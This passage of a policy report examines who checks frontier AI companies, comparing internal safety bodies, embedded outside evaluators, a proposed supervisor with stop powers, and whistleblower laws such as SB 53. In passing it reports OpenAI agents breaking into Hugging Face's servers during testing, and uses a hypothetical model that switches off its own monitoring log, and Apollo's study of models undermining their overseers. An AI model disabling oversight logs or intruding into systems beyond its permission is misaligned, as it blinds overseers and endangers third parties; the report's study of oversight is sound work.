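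Delegation was only part of the problem. Boeing had also failed to tell some FAA officials how powerful MCAS had become, and the committee found that FAA managers had sometimes sided with Boeing against their own engineers. The FAA could not easily have done all of the work itself, because the people who best understand a new aircraft are usually the ones designing it. Flying had also become much safer during the decades when the FAA delegated work.

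In 2020 Congress required the FAA to approve each employee whom Boeing selects to represent it, and forbade managers to interfere with these representatives. An expert panel reported in 2024 that Boeing's reorganisation had reduced the opportunities for retaliation, but that managers could still retaliate through salaries and lay-offs. In September 2025 the FAA proposed fines, alleging among other things that a Boeing employee had pressed a representative to approve a 737 MAX that the representative considered non-compliant, so that the company could deliver it on time.

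### Five questions about anyone who checks

These cases suggest five questions to ask about anyone who checks other people's work, including an outside evaluator at an AI company: who appoints her, who pays her, who can dismiss her, what she can see, and what she can stop.

| Who checks | Who appoints | Who pays | Who can dismiss | What they can see | What they can stop |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
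| Thiokol's engineers, 1986 | Thiokol | Thiokol, which relied on NASA's business | Thiokol | Flight and test data | Nothing themselves, though their managers could stop a launch |
| A NASA project's chief engineer | The centre's director, with the project manager's agreement | NASA, from outside the project's budget | NASA, not the project alone | The project's daily work | Acceptance of a serious risk, unless a superior overrules them |
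| A bank's risk officer | The bank | The bank, but not according to the desk's profits | The bank | The bank's own records | Trades, within the powers the bank grants |
| A bank supervisor | The state | The state, or a levy on banks | The state | Whatever the law lets them demand | Products, dividends and ultimately the bank's licence |
| Boeing's FAA representatives before 2020 | Boeing | Boeing | Boeing | Boeing's designs and tests | Approval of the parts they checked |

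A good answer to one question can't make up for a bad answer to another. Hardy had said he wouldn't launch against Thiokol's advice, so the company could have stopped Challenger by repeating its recommendation. But that decision belonged to its managers, who wanted to keep NASA as a customer.

The answers can also conflict. An FAA inspector is far more independent of Boeing than a Boeing engineer is, but she sees less of the design and may not recognise a problem. NASA tries to avoid this by having its technical authorities work alongside a project every day while someone outside the project pays them. They may still come to share the project's assumptions, including those about how much damage is normal. According to Rosenbacke and colleagues, NASA goes further for software on which astronauts' lives depend and requires a separate team with its own managers and budget to check the work.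 Such a team costs more and has to learn the software from the outside, but its members haven't spent years getting used to the faults.

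## Which arrangements inside AI companies protect scientific judgement?

AI companies have several internal bodies that are supposed to check their decisions, and in 2026 two also agreed to let outsiders work on their premises. The table compares the arrangements on the five questions from the previous section. Its last two rows cover auditors that six companies have promised the White House they will hire, and a supervisor that has only been proposed.

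| Who checks | Who appoints | Who pays | Who can dismiss | What they can see | What they can stop |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust | Existing trustees | Trustees have no financial stake | A large enough vote of stockholders can change the trust | What Anthropic tells them | Nothing directly, but they can replace most directors |
| Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer | Anthropic | Anthropic, partly in shares | Anthropic | Internal tests and safety reports | A launch, jointly with the chief executive |
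| OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee | The OpenAI Foundation's board | The Foundation | The Foundation's board | Safety reports and outside assessors' full findings | A release |
| OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group | OpenAI's leaders | OpenAI | OpenAI's leaders | Reports on a model's abilities and safeguards | Nothing, because it only recommends |
| Google DeepMind's safety councils | Google | Google | Google | Results that suggest a model is becoming dangerous | Approval of a safety plan |
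| Meta's reviewers | Meta | Meta | Meta | Internal risk assessments | Nothing, unless senior managers agree |
| METR at Anthropic | Anthropic invites METR | METR's donors | Anthropic can end the access | Much internal data, and staff interviews | Nothing |
| Outside assessors at OpenAI | OpenAI invites them | Not OpenAI, in at least one case | OpenAI can end the access | Selected models, tests and records | Nothing |
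| Auditors under the White House Accord | The company | Probably the company | Probably the company | Not yet settled | Nothing, as far as is known |
| The proposed supervisor | An independent body | A fund shared by several companies | The independent body | Whatever an employee can see | Large training runs, some releases and some uses of agents |

### Anthropic's trustees and scaling officer

The Long-Term Benefit Trust can replace most of the directors, who in turn appoint the chief executive, but this is a slow way to influence a launch. If a safety test goes badly a few days before a release, a trustee can't hold back the model herself. She would have to persuade the directors to delay it, or help to remove them and find others who would. The trust has elected directors, including Netflix co-founder Reed Hastings in May 2025, but there is no public case of it removing a director or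 changing a decision about a model.

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer is much more directly involved in model launches. The officer has to make sure that staff follow the company's Responsible Scaling Policy, which dates from September 2023 and sets out how Anthropic will handle models that could cause a catastrophe. Under the version in force in 2025, the officer and the chief executive decided together whether a model's safeguards were adequate, then reported their decision to the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust.

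In October 2024 Anthropic gave the post to Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer and one of the seven founders who together cast a majority of the stockholder votes. An ordinary manager could hardly dismiss him. But he also helps lead the research he is supposed to check, and he would lose a lot of money if the company failed.

The policy has changed at least one launch. In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stricter safeguards than any earlier model had needed, because its staff couldn't rule out that the model would help someone make a biological or chemical weapon. Nothing public suggests that the model came out late.

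### OpenAI's two committees

The Safety Advisory Group is a committee of senior OpenAI staff. Its members read reports on what a new model can do and how well the safeguards work, and then make a recommendation that the company's leaders can reject.

In July 2025 Sam Altman postponed the release of an open-weight model, one that anybody can download and run, so that staff could do more safety tests. OpenAI's researchers retrained a version of the model to be as dangerous as they could make it. OpenAI's advisory group reviewed the results and concluded that even this version fell short of the company's threshold for high risk. OpenAI released the original model in August. The company didn't disclose whether the group had asked for the delay.

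The Safety and Security Committee has much more power on paper. It belongs to the board of the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls the company. When OpenAI restructured in October 2025, it agreed with the attorney general of Delaware that the committee could demand extra safeguards or halt a release, even if the company's own risk thresholds allowed the release. The committee's chairman, Zico Kolter, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, sat on the Foundation's board but not on the company's. The Foundation's other directors sat on both, so most of the people who could remove him also had a duty to the business.

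Kolter declined to tell the Associated Press in November 2025 whether the committee had ever halted or changed a release, because its proceedings are confidential. Rosenbacke and colleagues write in *Who Can Say No?* that a power to stop something is "a claim, not a fact" if nobody has ever used or tested it. Outsiders can't tell whether this describes the committee's power. They also don't know whether either committee had any part in OpenAI's decision to slow work on a model in August 2026.

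### Google DeepMind and Meta

The 2025 versions of Google's Frontier Safety Framework require a safety plan when tests suggest that a model is approaching a dangerous ability. An internal council, such as DeepMind's AGI Safety Council or its Responsibility and Safety Council, then has to approve the plan. Google employs the council members and doesn't publish their decisions.

Google's review committees have turned down business, at least on a small scale. Reuters reported in 2021 that reviewers at Google Cloud had rejected a financial firm's request for AI to help decide whom to lend to, and had blocked new features for reading people's emotions. But these committees were not DeepMind's councils, and refusing one customer is much easier than delaying Gemini.

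Meta's Frontier AI Framework, published in February 2025, left decisions about risk to senior managers, who would hear from researchers inside and outside the company. In the best-documented case of a Meta review, legal, policy and engineering staff, including the chief ethicist, approved internal rules that allowed the company's chatbots to have romantic or "sensual" conversations with children. Reuters obtained the rules in August 2025, and Meta removed the passages allowing this after Reuters asked about them.

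### Employee-like access at Anthropic

On 12 September 2026, Dario Amodei proposed that every frontier company give outside evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access", and committed Anthropic to doing so at once. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) quotes the passage describing what the evaluators would do. They would verify that the company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents, and help assess both how models are trained and how they turn out. Amodei compared them to the supervisors who work inside banks. Sam Altman made the same commitment for OpenAI.

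Anthropic acted first. *An update on independent evaluators* (Anthropic, 15 October 2026) announced that a team from METR had begun to receive this access and would publish its results. *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026) reported that the team had six members and that the company could not veto their conclusions. Anthropic is also working with SecureBio, a nonprofit that studies biological risks, and with the consulting firm Accenture.

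Anthropic's own standard is that an evaluator shouldn't own shares in the company it evaluates or depend on it for money. Accenture meets that standard less clearly than METR does. In December 2025, Accenture announced a partnership with Anthropic to sell services built on Claude and to train about 30,000 of its staff to use the model. Accenture is far too large to need Anthropic's business, but its consultants who sell Claude would not welcome a finding that the model is unsafe.

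METR published its first large assessment on 5 November. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff had spent 11 weeks at Anthropic, interviewed about 15 employees and studied internal data on test scores, computing power and headcount. METR took no fee, though Anthropic let it use Claude for free. It concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The estimate is rough, ranging from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how METR analysed the tests (Lorica, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, 2026).

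The assessors also found a discrepancy between the public and private versions of an Anthropic report, which no outsider could have found alone. In August Anthropic had told the public that AI was speeding up its research "but not yet by a factor of 2". The private version, which METR was allowed to read, was less certain (Brinsa, 2026, *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*). It gave a best estimate of just under two, which Anthropic thought was more likely to be too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of the private figures and suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more.

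Anthropic's public statement made the company sound surer than it was, though it wasn't false. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with the company that the risk of a catastrophe had been low. METR also judged it plausible that the mid-July models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

The public had to take much of this on trust. Anthropic had the right to redact anything that wasn't already public, and METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that METR removed "a majority of the evidence we found most informative". Anthropic's reason was that the material could help other developers move faster, which may well be true of data about speeding up AI research. METR could publish its conclusions and list what was missing. But because outsiders couldn't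 check most of the key evidence, the finding was mostly what Aghion and Tirole call soft information for them, though it was hard information for METR.

This assessment isn't a fair test of employee-like access, because it began a month before Amodei made his promise and ended two weeks after Anthropic announced that the access had started. Lorica notes that METR didn't have unrestricted access to Anthropic's internal systems or unreleased models during the work.

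Gyges had argued in September that METR couldn't be a meaningful check on Anthropic because it was too close to the company, it was too small, and Anthropic could revoke any authority it had. METR had disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. An accountant with such ties to a client would probably have to step aside. The November reports are some evidence against the first objection, since METR's staff published a conclusion that embarrassed Anthropic. But two and a half people are still very few to check a company that spends billions of dollars a quarter on compute, and Gyges seems to be right that Anthropic could revoke METR's authority.

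### OpenAI's pilot

OpenAI announced a narrower version on 16 November. It chose METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire, and each has its own terms. The section on dismissals above describes the version's limits on talking to employees.

Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* gives the most detailed account of these arrangements. Transluce's staff will spend six weeks, starting in early December, judging how well OpenAI's own tests detect deception and manipulation by its models. They can use a handful of models, including at least one that OpenAI hasn't released, and can read the models' unedited reasoning. OpenAI has to approve each member of the team and can ask for redactions. It pays for computing but not for Transluce's work. Transluce says this access "is not comparable to 'employee-level' or 'employee-like' access".

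The agreement also stops Transluce from publishing any results about unreleased models. That is a serious gap, because a company may use such a model internally for months, and OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's servers during internal testing. But the Safety and Security Committee will get the unredacted findings, and Transluce can complain to it directly about access. This may be the most useful part of the pilot, because the committee can halt a release and will have a source of information that doesn't depend on OpenAI's executives.

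Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six who will spend four months inside OpenAI studying whether models try to undermine the people who train and control them, and whether anybody would notice. Apollo's terms, which Mowshowitz quotes, don't let OpenAI redact a finding merely because it is unfavourable. But the team can't publish what an employee tells them unless OpenAI formally confirms it or they can establish it some other way. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, they can report the refusal, which at least makes refusing awkward.

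Suppose a researcher like Ines tells an Apollo assessor that a model switches off its log in 4.5% of jobs. The assessor can publish that number if he can rerun the test. But if she tells him that her manager refused to give her 2,000 more runs, he can't check this with a test, so he would need OpenAI to confirm it or a document that shows it. The rule therefore protects findings about models much better than findings about how the company treats the people who study them.

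Goodfire, which studies the inner workings of models, has a different role because its main readers will be OpenAI's own researchers. Mowshowitz thought this looked a lot like contract work. He also cited a report by The Information that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire had turned it down. He considered all four organisations good choices, but noted that OpenAI's announcement didn't mention Altman's promise.

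OpenAI told NPR that no standards for such assessments exist yet. Its head of frontier assurance, Lama Ahmad, wrote that the assessors were getting deep access to some of the company's most sensitive tools and models. OpenAI has just had a serious security failure, so a cautious start is reasonable. But Altman chose the words "employee-like access" in September, when he presumably knew about the failure.

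The speed at which companies replace models will be a problem for every such arrangement. OpenAI may replace some of the models Apollo examines before the four-month pilot ends. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that embedding evaluators may achieve little if they lack access or resources, or if their findings have little influence on decisions.

### The White House Accord

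AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments, with President Trump on 29 September 2026. (His administration calls all AI "super intelligence".) According to Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026), the White House announced on 3 December that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due by 31 January 2027.

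A company has to hire its auditor a month before the standards are due, so it may choose one before anybody has settled what the auditor will assess. The effect of the new internal safety teams will depend on who can dissolve them. A promise to have such a team is easy to keep, since all the leading laboratories have had one at some point and OpenAI has had several.

Anthropic says the pledge is to work with "independent external auditors or evaluators", which is broad enough to cover what it and OpenAI already do. Mowshowitz finds plausible OpenAI's claim that its pilot meets the Accord. If so, the Accord may change little at those two companies and more at the others.

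### Bills in California and Washington

California and New York already require developers to publish a safety framework and reports on their most advanced models, as Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* notes. The California bill that OpenAI backed at the last moment also addresses independent audits. Anthropic's June 2026 proposal to Congress would require each frontier developer to engage at least one qualified independent evaluator.

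OpenAI published a proposal for federal law at about the same time. *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), a critique from the Institute for Security and Technology, found that the proposal specified how it would override state laws in far more detail than it specified the institutions that would carry out assessments, most of which did not yet exist. A company that wants a single national rule has an obvious reason to write the part overriding state laws first.

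The federal government tests some models before their release. Claims Journal's *Google, Microsoft to Give US Agency Early Access to AI Models* (2026) reports that Google, Microsoft and xAI agreed in May to let the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation examine their models, as OpenAI and Anthropic already did. The evaluators work for the government, so no company can fire them, but they examine a finished model and see little of the company that made it.

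The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft with one Republican backer, would put government evaluators inside the companies. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) compares it with two other proposals, Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act and Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. None had become law by 4 December, and any that haven't passed when the new Congress meets in January 2027 will lapse. Even if the SAFE AI Act passed, most of its measures would take another 18 months to start.

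### A supervisor who can say no

Nobody in the table who works outside the companies can stop anything today, except possibly OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee, if the Foundation counts as outside. In an October 2026 paper, Rosenbacke and colleagues say they want to change that. They define control as the ability of identifiable people to detect a serious problem, challenge a decision, and prevent or interrupt it in time to make a difference.

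They propose a team inside each laboratory with the same access as employees. The laboratories would pay for these teams through a shared fund, so that none of them paid its own supervisor. A supervisor with a concern would take it to a named senior person at the laboratory, then to the board, then to an independent body, with a time limit at each step. If that failed, she could stop three kinds of action:

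- starting a training run that uses more than a stated amount of computing power
- releasing a model whose abilities exceed a stated level
- letting AI agents operate outside a closed test environment.

The paper proposes three steps. The first, which a laboratory could take alone, is to publish who holds each power, who can override them, how long each model took to build and how long an independent review took. The laboratory would also commit in advance to what a review must cover before the next big step. The second step is the stop, agreed by contract, and the third is a law. The contract would take effect only after a set number of laboratories had signed, since a stop that bound only one of them would give its lead to the others.

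Before acting on an important decision, the laboratory would also record who supplied the evidence, who objected, who decided, and whether anyone could still reverse the decision. A public summary would name the decision-maker. The objectors' names would stay with the supervisor, so that a junior person could object without suffering for it.

This would have changed Ines's position a good deal. The launch committee could still have added a second log and released the model on schedule, but one named person would have had to answer her finding in writing, and a supervisor outside the company's control would have read both the finding and the answer. She would have got the extra 2,000 runs only if the supervisor had insisted on them.

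### Cost, secrecy, capture and accountability

A mistaken stop would cost a company far more than the supervisors' salaries. Suppose six companies each had a team of 20 supervisors, each costing $1 million a year because they could otherwise work for a laboratory. Each company would pay $20 million a year. Anthropic's bill for computing and infrastructure came to almost $10 billion between July and September 2026, which is more than $20 million every five hours. If a new model would raise Anthropic's revenue by 10% from its second-quarter level, a two-week delay would lose it about $180 million, even if no customers went to a rival. Rosenbacke and colleagues suggest a short emergency stop that only the independent body could extend, and a fast right of appeal, which would limit the damage from a mistaken stop but not prevent one. They also concede that fixed costs would burden small developers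 most.

Under the paper's draft terms for the independent body, no contributor could supply more than 20% of the fund, so it would need at least five contributors. If Anthropic and OpenAI were the only AI companies to join, they could provide at most 40% between them, and the rest would have to come from large investors, who may want the companies to move fast.

Under the proposal, companies would show some outsiders more, but the public only a little more. A supervisor would know about unreleased models and unfixed weaknesses, which would make her a target for spies and a possible source of leaks. Anthropic and OpenAI have already accepted some of that risk with their evaluators. Companies may find it harder to accept a single independent body that learns about problems at all of them. They could send it only the evidence for disputes that reach it, which would reduce the risk but make it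 harder for the body to notice that two companies had the same fault.

The hardest objection to answer is that laboratories may capture their supervisors. People who can judge a frontier model have often worked for a laboratory or hope to, and a supervisor who spends years in the building may come to share its assumptions, as NASA's engineers did about damaged O-rings. The paper recommends fixed terms and a waiting period before a supervisor can take a job at the laboratory. It would give no laboratory a seat on the independent body, whose five to seven members would serve for three years and could be removed only by fellow members. But the draft terms don't specify who would choose the first members, and that choice would shape the body's later work. The paper describes itself as a start, and three of the four people who wrote it disclose that they work on tools for reviewing decisions.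 The proposal would enlarge the market for those tools.

A supervisor would also make accountability less clear in one respect. Anthropic's directors answer to its stockholders for a launch that goes wrong or a delay that loses customers. If the supervisor ordered the delay, the directors could fairly blame her, and the stockholders couldn't dismiss her. If she let a dangerous model through, the directors might point out that she had raised no objection. Rosenbacke and colleagues propose that the supervisor record her decisions not to act as well as her stops, so that someone could review both. They accept that this only moves the question to the reviewer, and that "there is no last checker, only the next one". A legislature could at least make a supervisor answer to a court or an elected government. A contract among companies couldn't do that, and a company could withdraw from it when a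 stop threatened years of its work.

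## What protects an employee who disagrees?

Suppose Ines works in California for one of the largest AI companies, and two months after the launch she finds that the model can switch off the second log as well. She now believes somebody could use the model to attack hospitals or power stations without the company noticing in time. She wants the company to withdraw it, but her manager thinks the risk is acceptable. She can still use an internal hotline, write to the board, report to a regulator or talk to the press, and her legal protection is different in each case.

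### Dangers that break no law

Whistleblower laws mostly protect people who report lawbreaking. A bank clerk who reports money laundering can point to the statute that forbids it, but no statute forbids a company from selling a model with an unreliable log. California's general whistleblower law, section 1102.5 of its Labor Code, applies only if employees have reasonable cause to believe their information discloses a violation of the law.

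No single federal law protects all private-sector whistleblowers; separate laws cover particular industries and kinds of wrongdoing. One federal law protects people who warn of a "substantial and specific danger" to the public, but Sayidali and colleagues point out that it covers only government employees. Most states protect only reports of lawbreaking, though New York is an exception.

Protection can also depend on whom an employee tells. In 2018 the US Supreme Court ruled that the Dodd-Frank Act, which protects people who report securities violations, doesn't protect someone who has reported only inside their company. The AI Whistleblower Initiative, a nonprofit, cites the ruling in *OpenAI Expands Their Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) and advises people with serious concerns to see a lawyer before raising them internally.

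### What SB 53 covers

California filled part of the gap with SB 53, which took effect in January 2026 and applies to companies that train models with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations. Under the text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), such a company may not retaliate against a "covered employee" for reporting a "specific and substantial danger to the public health or safety" that results from a catastrophic risk, or for reporting a breach of the law's transparency rules.

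A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The model must also give expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, carry out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evade the control of its developer or user. A fall in share prices doesn't count as property damage.

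A covered employee is one responsible for "assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents", such as deaths caused by a model that has escaped control. Ines almost certainly qualifies, because her job is to look for such risks. A colleague who designs the chat window and notices the same fault probably doesn't qualify, and a contractor doesn't.

Ines must show that she had reasonable cause to believe her information disclosed a danger of disaster, but she needn't prove that the disaster will happen. This could still be difficult, because her tests show that the model switches off logs, and she would have to explain how that could lead to 50 deaths or a billion dollars of damage.

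She might find it easier to report a breach of the transparency rules. A developer with annual revenue above $500 million must publish a safety framework and follow it, and may not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. If her company's framework promises logs that the model can't switch off, she can report a broken promise without estimating casualties. So can the colleague who designs the chat window, because breaking the promise violates the law and section 1102.5 protects all employees who report violations. (This also gives companies a reason to promise less.)

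If the company dismisses Ines, she can sue. She has to show that her report probably contributed to the dismissal. The company must then prove, by "clear and convincing evidence", that it would have dismissed her anyway for legitimate reasons. An employee who broke a minor rule could therefore win if her managers would otherwise have overlooked it. A court can block the retaliation while the case continues, taking into account whether the retaliation would frighten her colleagues. If she wins, the court can make the company pay her legal fees.

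Luskin (2025), in *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections*, objected that SB 53 doesn't explicitly provide for back pay or damages and doesn't stop companies from forcing employees into private arbitration. Employees can still seek remedies under other California laws, but Luskin expected long and expensive arguments about which ones apply.

### The September amendments

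Early drafts of SB 53 protected all employees, contractors and board members. The San Francisco Public Press traced the narrower definition of who is protected to amendments made between 2 and 5 September 2025, shortly before the bill passed. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025) lists the removal of contractors among several changes meant to "address opposition concerns". Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote the bill, couldn't recall the details when the newspaper asked.

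Sunny Gandhi of Encode AI, which co-sponsored the bill, defended the narrower version. He said that protecting too many people would lead to more unfair use of the protections, and that companies' concerns about trade secrets deserved to be taken seriously. But contractors in the AI industry often outnumber employees, and the first person to notice a fault may not work in safety. Jacob Coxon, who worked on pretraining, might not have qualified as a covered employee.

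SB 53 lets covered employees report a danger before it has hurt anyone, so its text doesn't support the newspaper's further claim that the law generally protects employees only after harm has occurred. Deaths and injuries appear in the definition of a critical safety incident, but that definition determines which employees the law covers, not what they may report. Tracy Rosenberg of Oakland Privacy made a stronger criticism, that an employee would need "a crystal ball" to know that a fault could cause so much damage. The law's standard, "reasonable cause to believe", requires less than that, but nobody will know how much less until a court decides a case.

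### From the manager to the board

SB 53 protects what Ines tells a person with authority over her, so her conversation with her manager is protected if it concerns a danger the law covers. She would be wise to put it in writing, because she may later have to prove it happened.

The largest developers must also provide a channel for anonymous reports. To use it, an employee needs only a good-faith belief in the danger. The company must update her every month and share reports at least once a quarter with its officers and directors, except any she accuses. Ines's warning should therefore reach the board even if she never approaches a director, though it could take three months. If only three people ran the tests, others may soon work out that she sent the report.

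At OpenAI, reports go to the Compliance team, which can pass a safety concern to senior leaders, the Safety Advisory Group or the Safety and Security Committee. OpenAI's *Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) describes this process as a check on whether the right people made the decision with enough information, not a formal investigation. If a launch committee had discussed Ines's new finding for an hour and decided to keep selling the model, Compliance could reasonably close the matter.

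An employee who disagrees could write to a director herself. SB 53 doesn't name the board among those she may tell, though a court might accept that a director has authority over her. AIWI found that OpenAI's policy gives employees no way to appeal directly to the Safety and Security Committee.

Employees who report concerns internally may face more retaliation than those who don't. According to AIWI's *Anthropic Publishes Their (Partial) Whistleblowing Policy* (2025), people who had first reported internally accounted for 75% of successful cases at the Securities and Exchange Commission in 2021 and 95% of the retaliation cases it documented. If both figures described the same population, retaliation would be about six times as common among people who reported internally. But the first figure covers only successful cases. If, for example, 90% of all whistleblowers start internally, retaliation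 would be only about twice as common among them. Some difference is inevitable because a company can't retaliate over a report it doesn't know about.

### The companies' policies

OpenAI published its first policy for raising concerns in October 2024, after the dispute over its exit agreements, and expanded it from three pages to 13 in January 2026. AIWI judged that the new version at least partly met eight of AIWI's 13 recommendations, and called it the most comprehensive policy from any frontier company. AIWI welcomed its deadlines, which include an acknowledgement within two working days and an update within 30 calendar days. However, those deadlines appear in the part about misconduct. In the part about safety concerns, OpenAI promises only that Compliance will tell the employee when its review has ended.

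Anthropic published a narrower policy in December 2025 for reporting breaches of its Responsible Scaling Policy. Reports go to the Responsible Scaling Officer, who was then Jared Kaplan, and reports about him go to the company's president. Both are founders of the company, and the officer helps decide whether a model is safe to release. Anthropic also promised to monitor how well the policy works, and AIWI thought no other frontier company had publicly made that commitment.

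The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risks, surveyed companies for *Whistleblowing policies* (2025). xAI answered that it had a policy but kept it private, and the Chinese company Z.ai preferred not to answer. Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI still hadn't published their policies in January 2026. When AIWI campaigned for publication, one company sent it a cease-and-desist letter, according to The Information, which didn't name the company.

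A company policy also protects employees less than a law does. American employment contracts usually preserve the company's right to dismiss people at will, and AIWI warned that a promise not to retaliate may be unenforceable unless the company makes it binding.

Interviews show that some employees don't know about these channels or don't trust them, but no published survey seems to have measured how common this is. *Call on AI Companies*, an appeal from AIWI's campaign, reports that many current and former insiders interviewed didn't know, understand or trust their company's system. One said, "I'm not well-informed about our company's whistleblowing procedures".

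AIWI has since designed an anonymous online survey with Coventry University for employees of Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft AI, OpenAI and xAI. Its questions cover which channels people know about and what stops them from speaking up, and include some that only an insider should be able to answer, to screen out impostors. No results seem to have appeared yet. Any results may overrepresent people with a grievance and underrepresent those who are too frightened to take part.

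### The regulator and the press

SB 53 protects Ines if she reports the danger to California's Attorney General or a federal authority. She needs the same reasonable cause as before, but doesn't have to tell her employer. OpenAI's policy confirms this for its own staff. By July 2024, according to ThePrint, whistleblowers had complained to the SEC that OpenAI's agreements required employees to get the company's consent before disclosing information to federal regulators.

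The Attorney General could sue Ines's company for breaking the transparency rules, but the penalty can't exceed $1 million per violation. Anthropic took in that much about every 11 minutes in the second quarter of 2026. SB 53 doesn't give him the power to order a model off the market, so Ines could keep her job and still fail to get the model withdrawn.

SB 53 doesn't protect what an employee tells a journalist or an outside evaluator. Two of the researchers OpenAI dismissed in October 2026 said the company had objected to their contact with evaluators. OpenAI's policy treats leaking confidential information to the media as misconduct. Insiders therefore tend to rely on anonymity. AIWI has documented six named people who spoke out about AI and technology companies and 16 anonymous cases, and found that anonymous reports through journalists now far outnumber public ones.

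### The "Right to Warn" letter

In June 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind asked for protection that would extend to public warnings. All four signatories who still worked at OpenAI withheld their names. Their letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Hilton, Kokotajlo and colleagues, 2024), asked AI companies to commit to four things:

1. They would not forbid criticism of the company over risks, or punish it by interfering with vested shares or other benefits.
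2. They would provide a verifiably anonymous way to raise concerns with the board, regulators and a suitable independent organisation.
3. They would let staff raise concerns with those bodies and with the public, as long as staff protected trade secrets.
4. They would not retaliate against people who publicly shared confidential information about risks after other processes had failed.

The usual objection to the letter's fourth request is that an employee would decide for herself whether the other processes had failed and which secrets the public needed to know. She might be wrong about the danger, and nobody can take back a secret once it is public. The letter also said that staff should be free to go straight to the public until their company had an adequate anonymous process. OpenAI (2026) allows staff to raise concerns but, citing national security, forbids them to reveal trade secrets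 unless the law protects the disclosure.

Saunders is a former OpenAI researcher who signed the "Right to Warn" letter. In *My Perspective On "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence"*, he separates trade secrets, which would help another organisation copy a system, from other confidential information, such as internal discussions. Ines could publish her figure of 4.5% without helping a competitor. But a description of how to make the model switch off its log could help an attacker even if it was useless to a competitor, so his distinction doesn't remove the danger of misuse.

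Companies could also meet the objection themselves by creating an adequate anonymous process, which the signatories agreed to use first once it existed. OpenAI's hotline is only a partial solution because the company's own Compliance team receives the reports.

### Europe and Congress

Since August 2026, the EU's Whistleblower Directive has protected people who report breaches of the EU's AI Act. The Act requires developers of the most capable models to assess and reduce systemic risks. A developer that ignores such a risk may be breaking the law, so an employee can report it as a breach. The directive also protects disclosures to the press in limited circumstances, for example when the authorities have failed to act in time or the danger to the public is imminent. Ines probably couldn't use the directive from California. In London, a British law protects DeepMind's staff if they report a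 danger to anyone's health or safety, even if the danger doesn't break a law.

The proposed U.S. Senate's *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* would protect employees across the United States.

| | SB 53 | EU directive | Proposed federal act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who has protection | Employees responsible for serious safety risks | Employees, contractors, job applicants, shareholders and others | Current and former employees and contractors |
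| What they can report | Danger from a catastrophic risk, or a breach of SB 53 | Breaches of EU law, including the AI Act | Violations of federal law involving AI, poor responses to a "substantial and specific danger", and security lapses |
| Whom they can tell | Superiors, some colleagues, the Attorney General and federal authorities | The company, the authorities and sometimes the public | Superiors, some colleagues, regulators, law enforcement and Congress |
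| What happens after retaliation | Court orders and lawyers' fees, with damages left unclear | The employer must justify the penalty, and national law sets the remedies | Reinstatement, double back pay and damages, with no forced arbitration |

The federal bill has no 50-casualty threshold, which would help Ines. She could report that her company failed to respond appropriately to a danger, but the company would answer that it had responded by adding a second log.

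Legisletter's *S. 1792* showed in June 2026 that the whistleblower bill hadn't moved since the Senate sent it to a committee in May 2025. Two of its sponsors, Chuck Grassley and Chris Coons, proposed nearly identical protections in June 2026 as an amendment to the annual defence bill. Congress was still working on the defence bill in early December, and it is unclear whether the final version will include the protections. The whistleblower bill will lapse in January 2027 if it hasn't passed.

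LawAI's *How to design AI whistleblower legislation* says that whistleblower protections have been less controversial than one might expect, even among industry figures who usually oppose regulation. Yet The Information reported that OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI companies had lobbied against laws containing these protections, arguing that they could expose trade secrets. Because the protections are popular, companies may find it easier to narrow them privately than to oppose them in public.

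### Penalties that are hard to prove

A company can punish Ines without dismissing her. It can pass her over for promotion, deny her computing chips or stop inviting her to the meetings where people decide what to test. The EU directive lists withheld promotions and bad performance reviews as forms of retaliation. OpenAI's policy goes further than most laws by including reduced responsibilities and a pattern of deliberate isolation. But it excludes "honest feedback or performance management", and a manager would probably describe a lost promotion that way.

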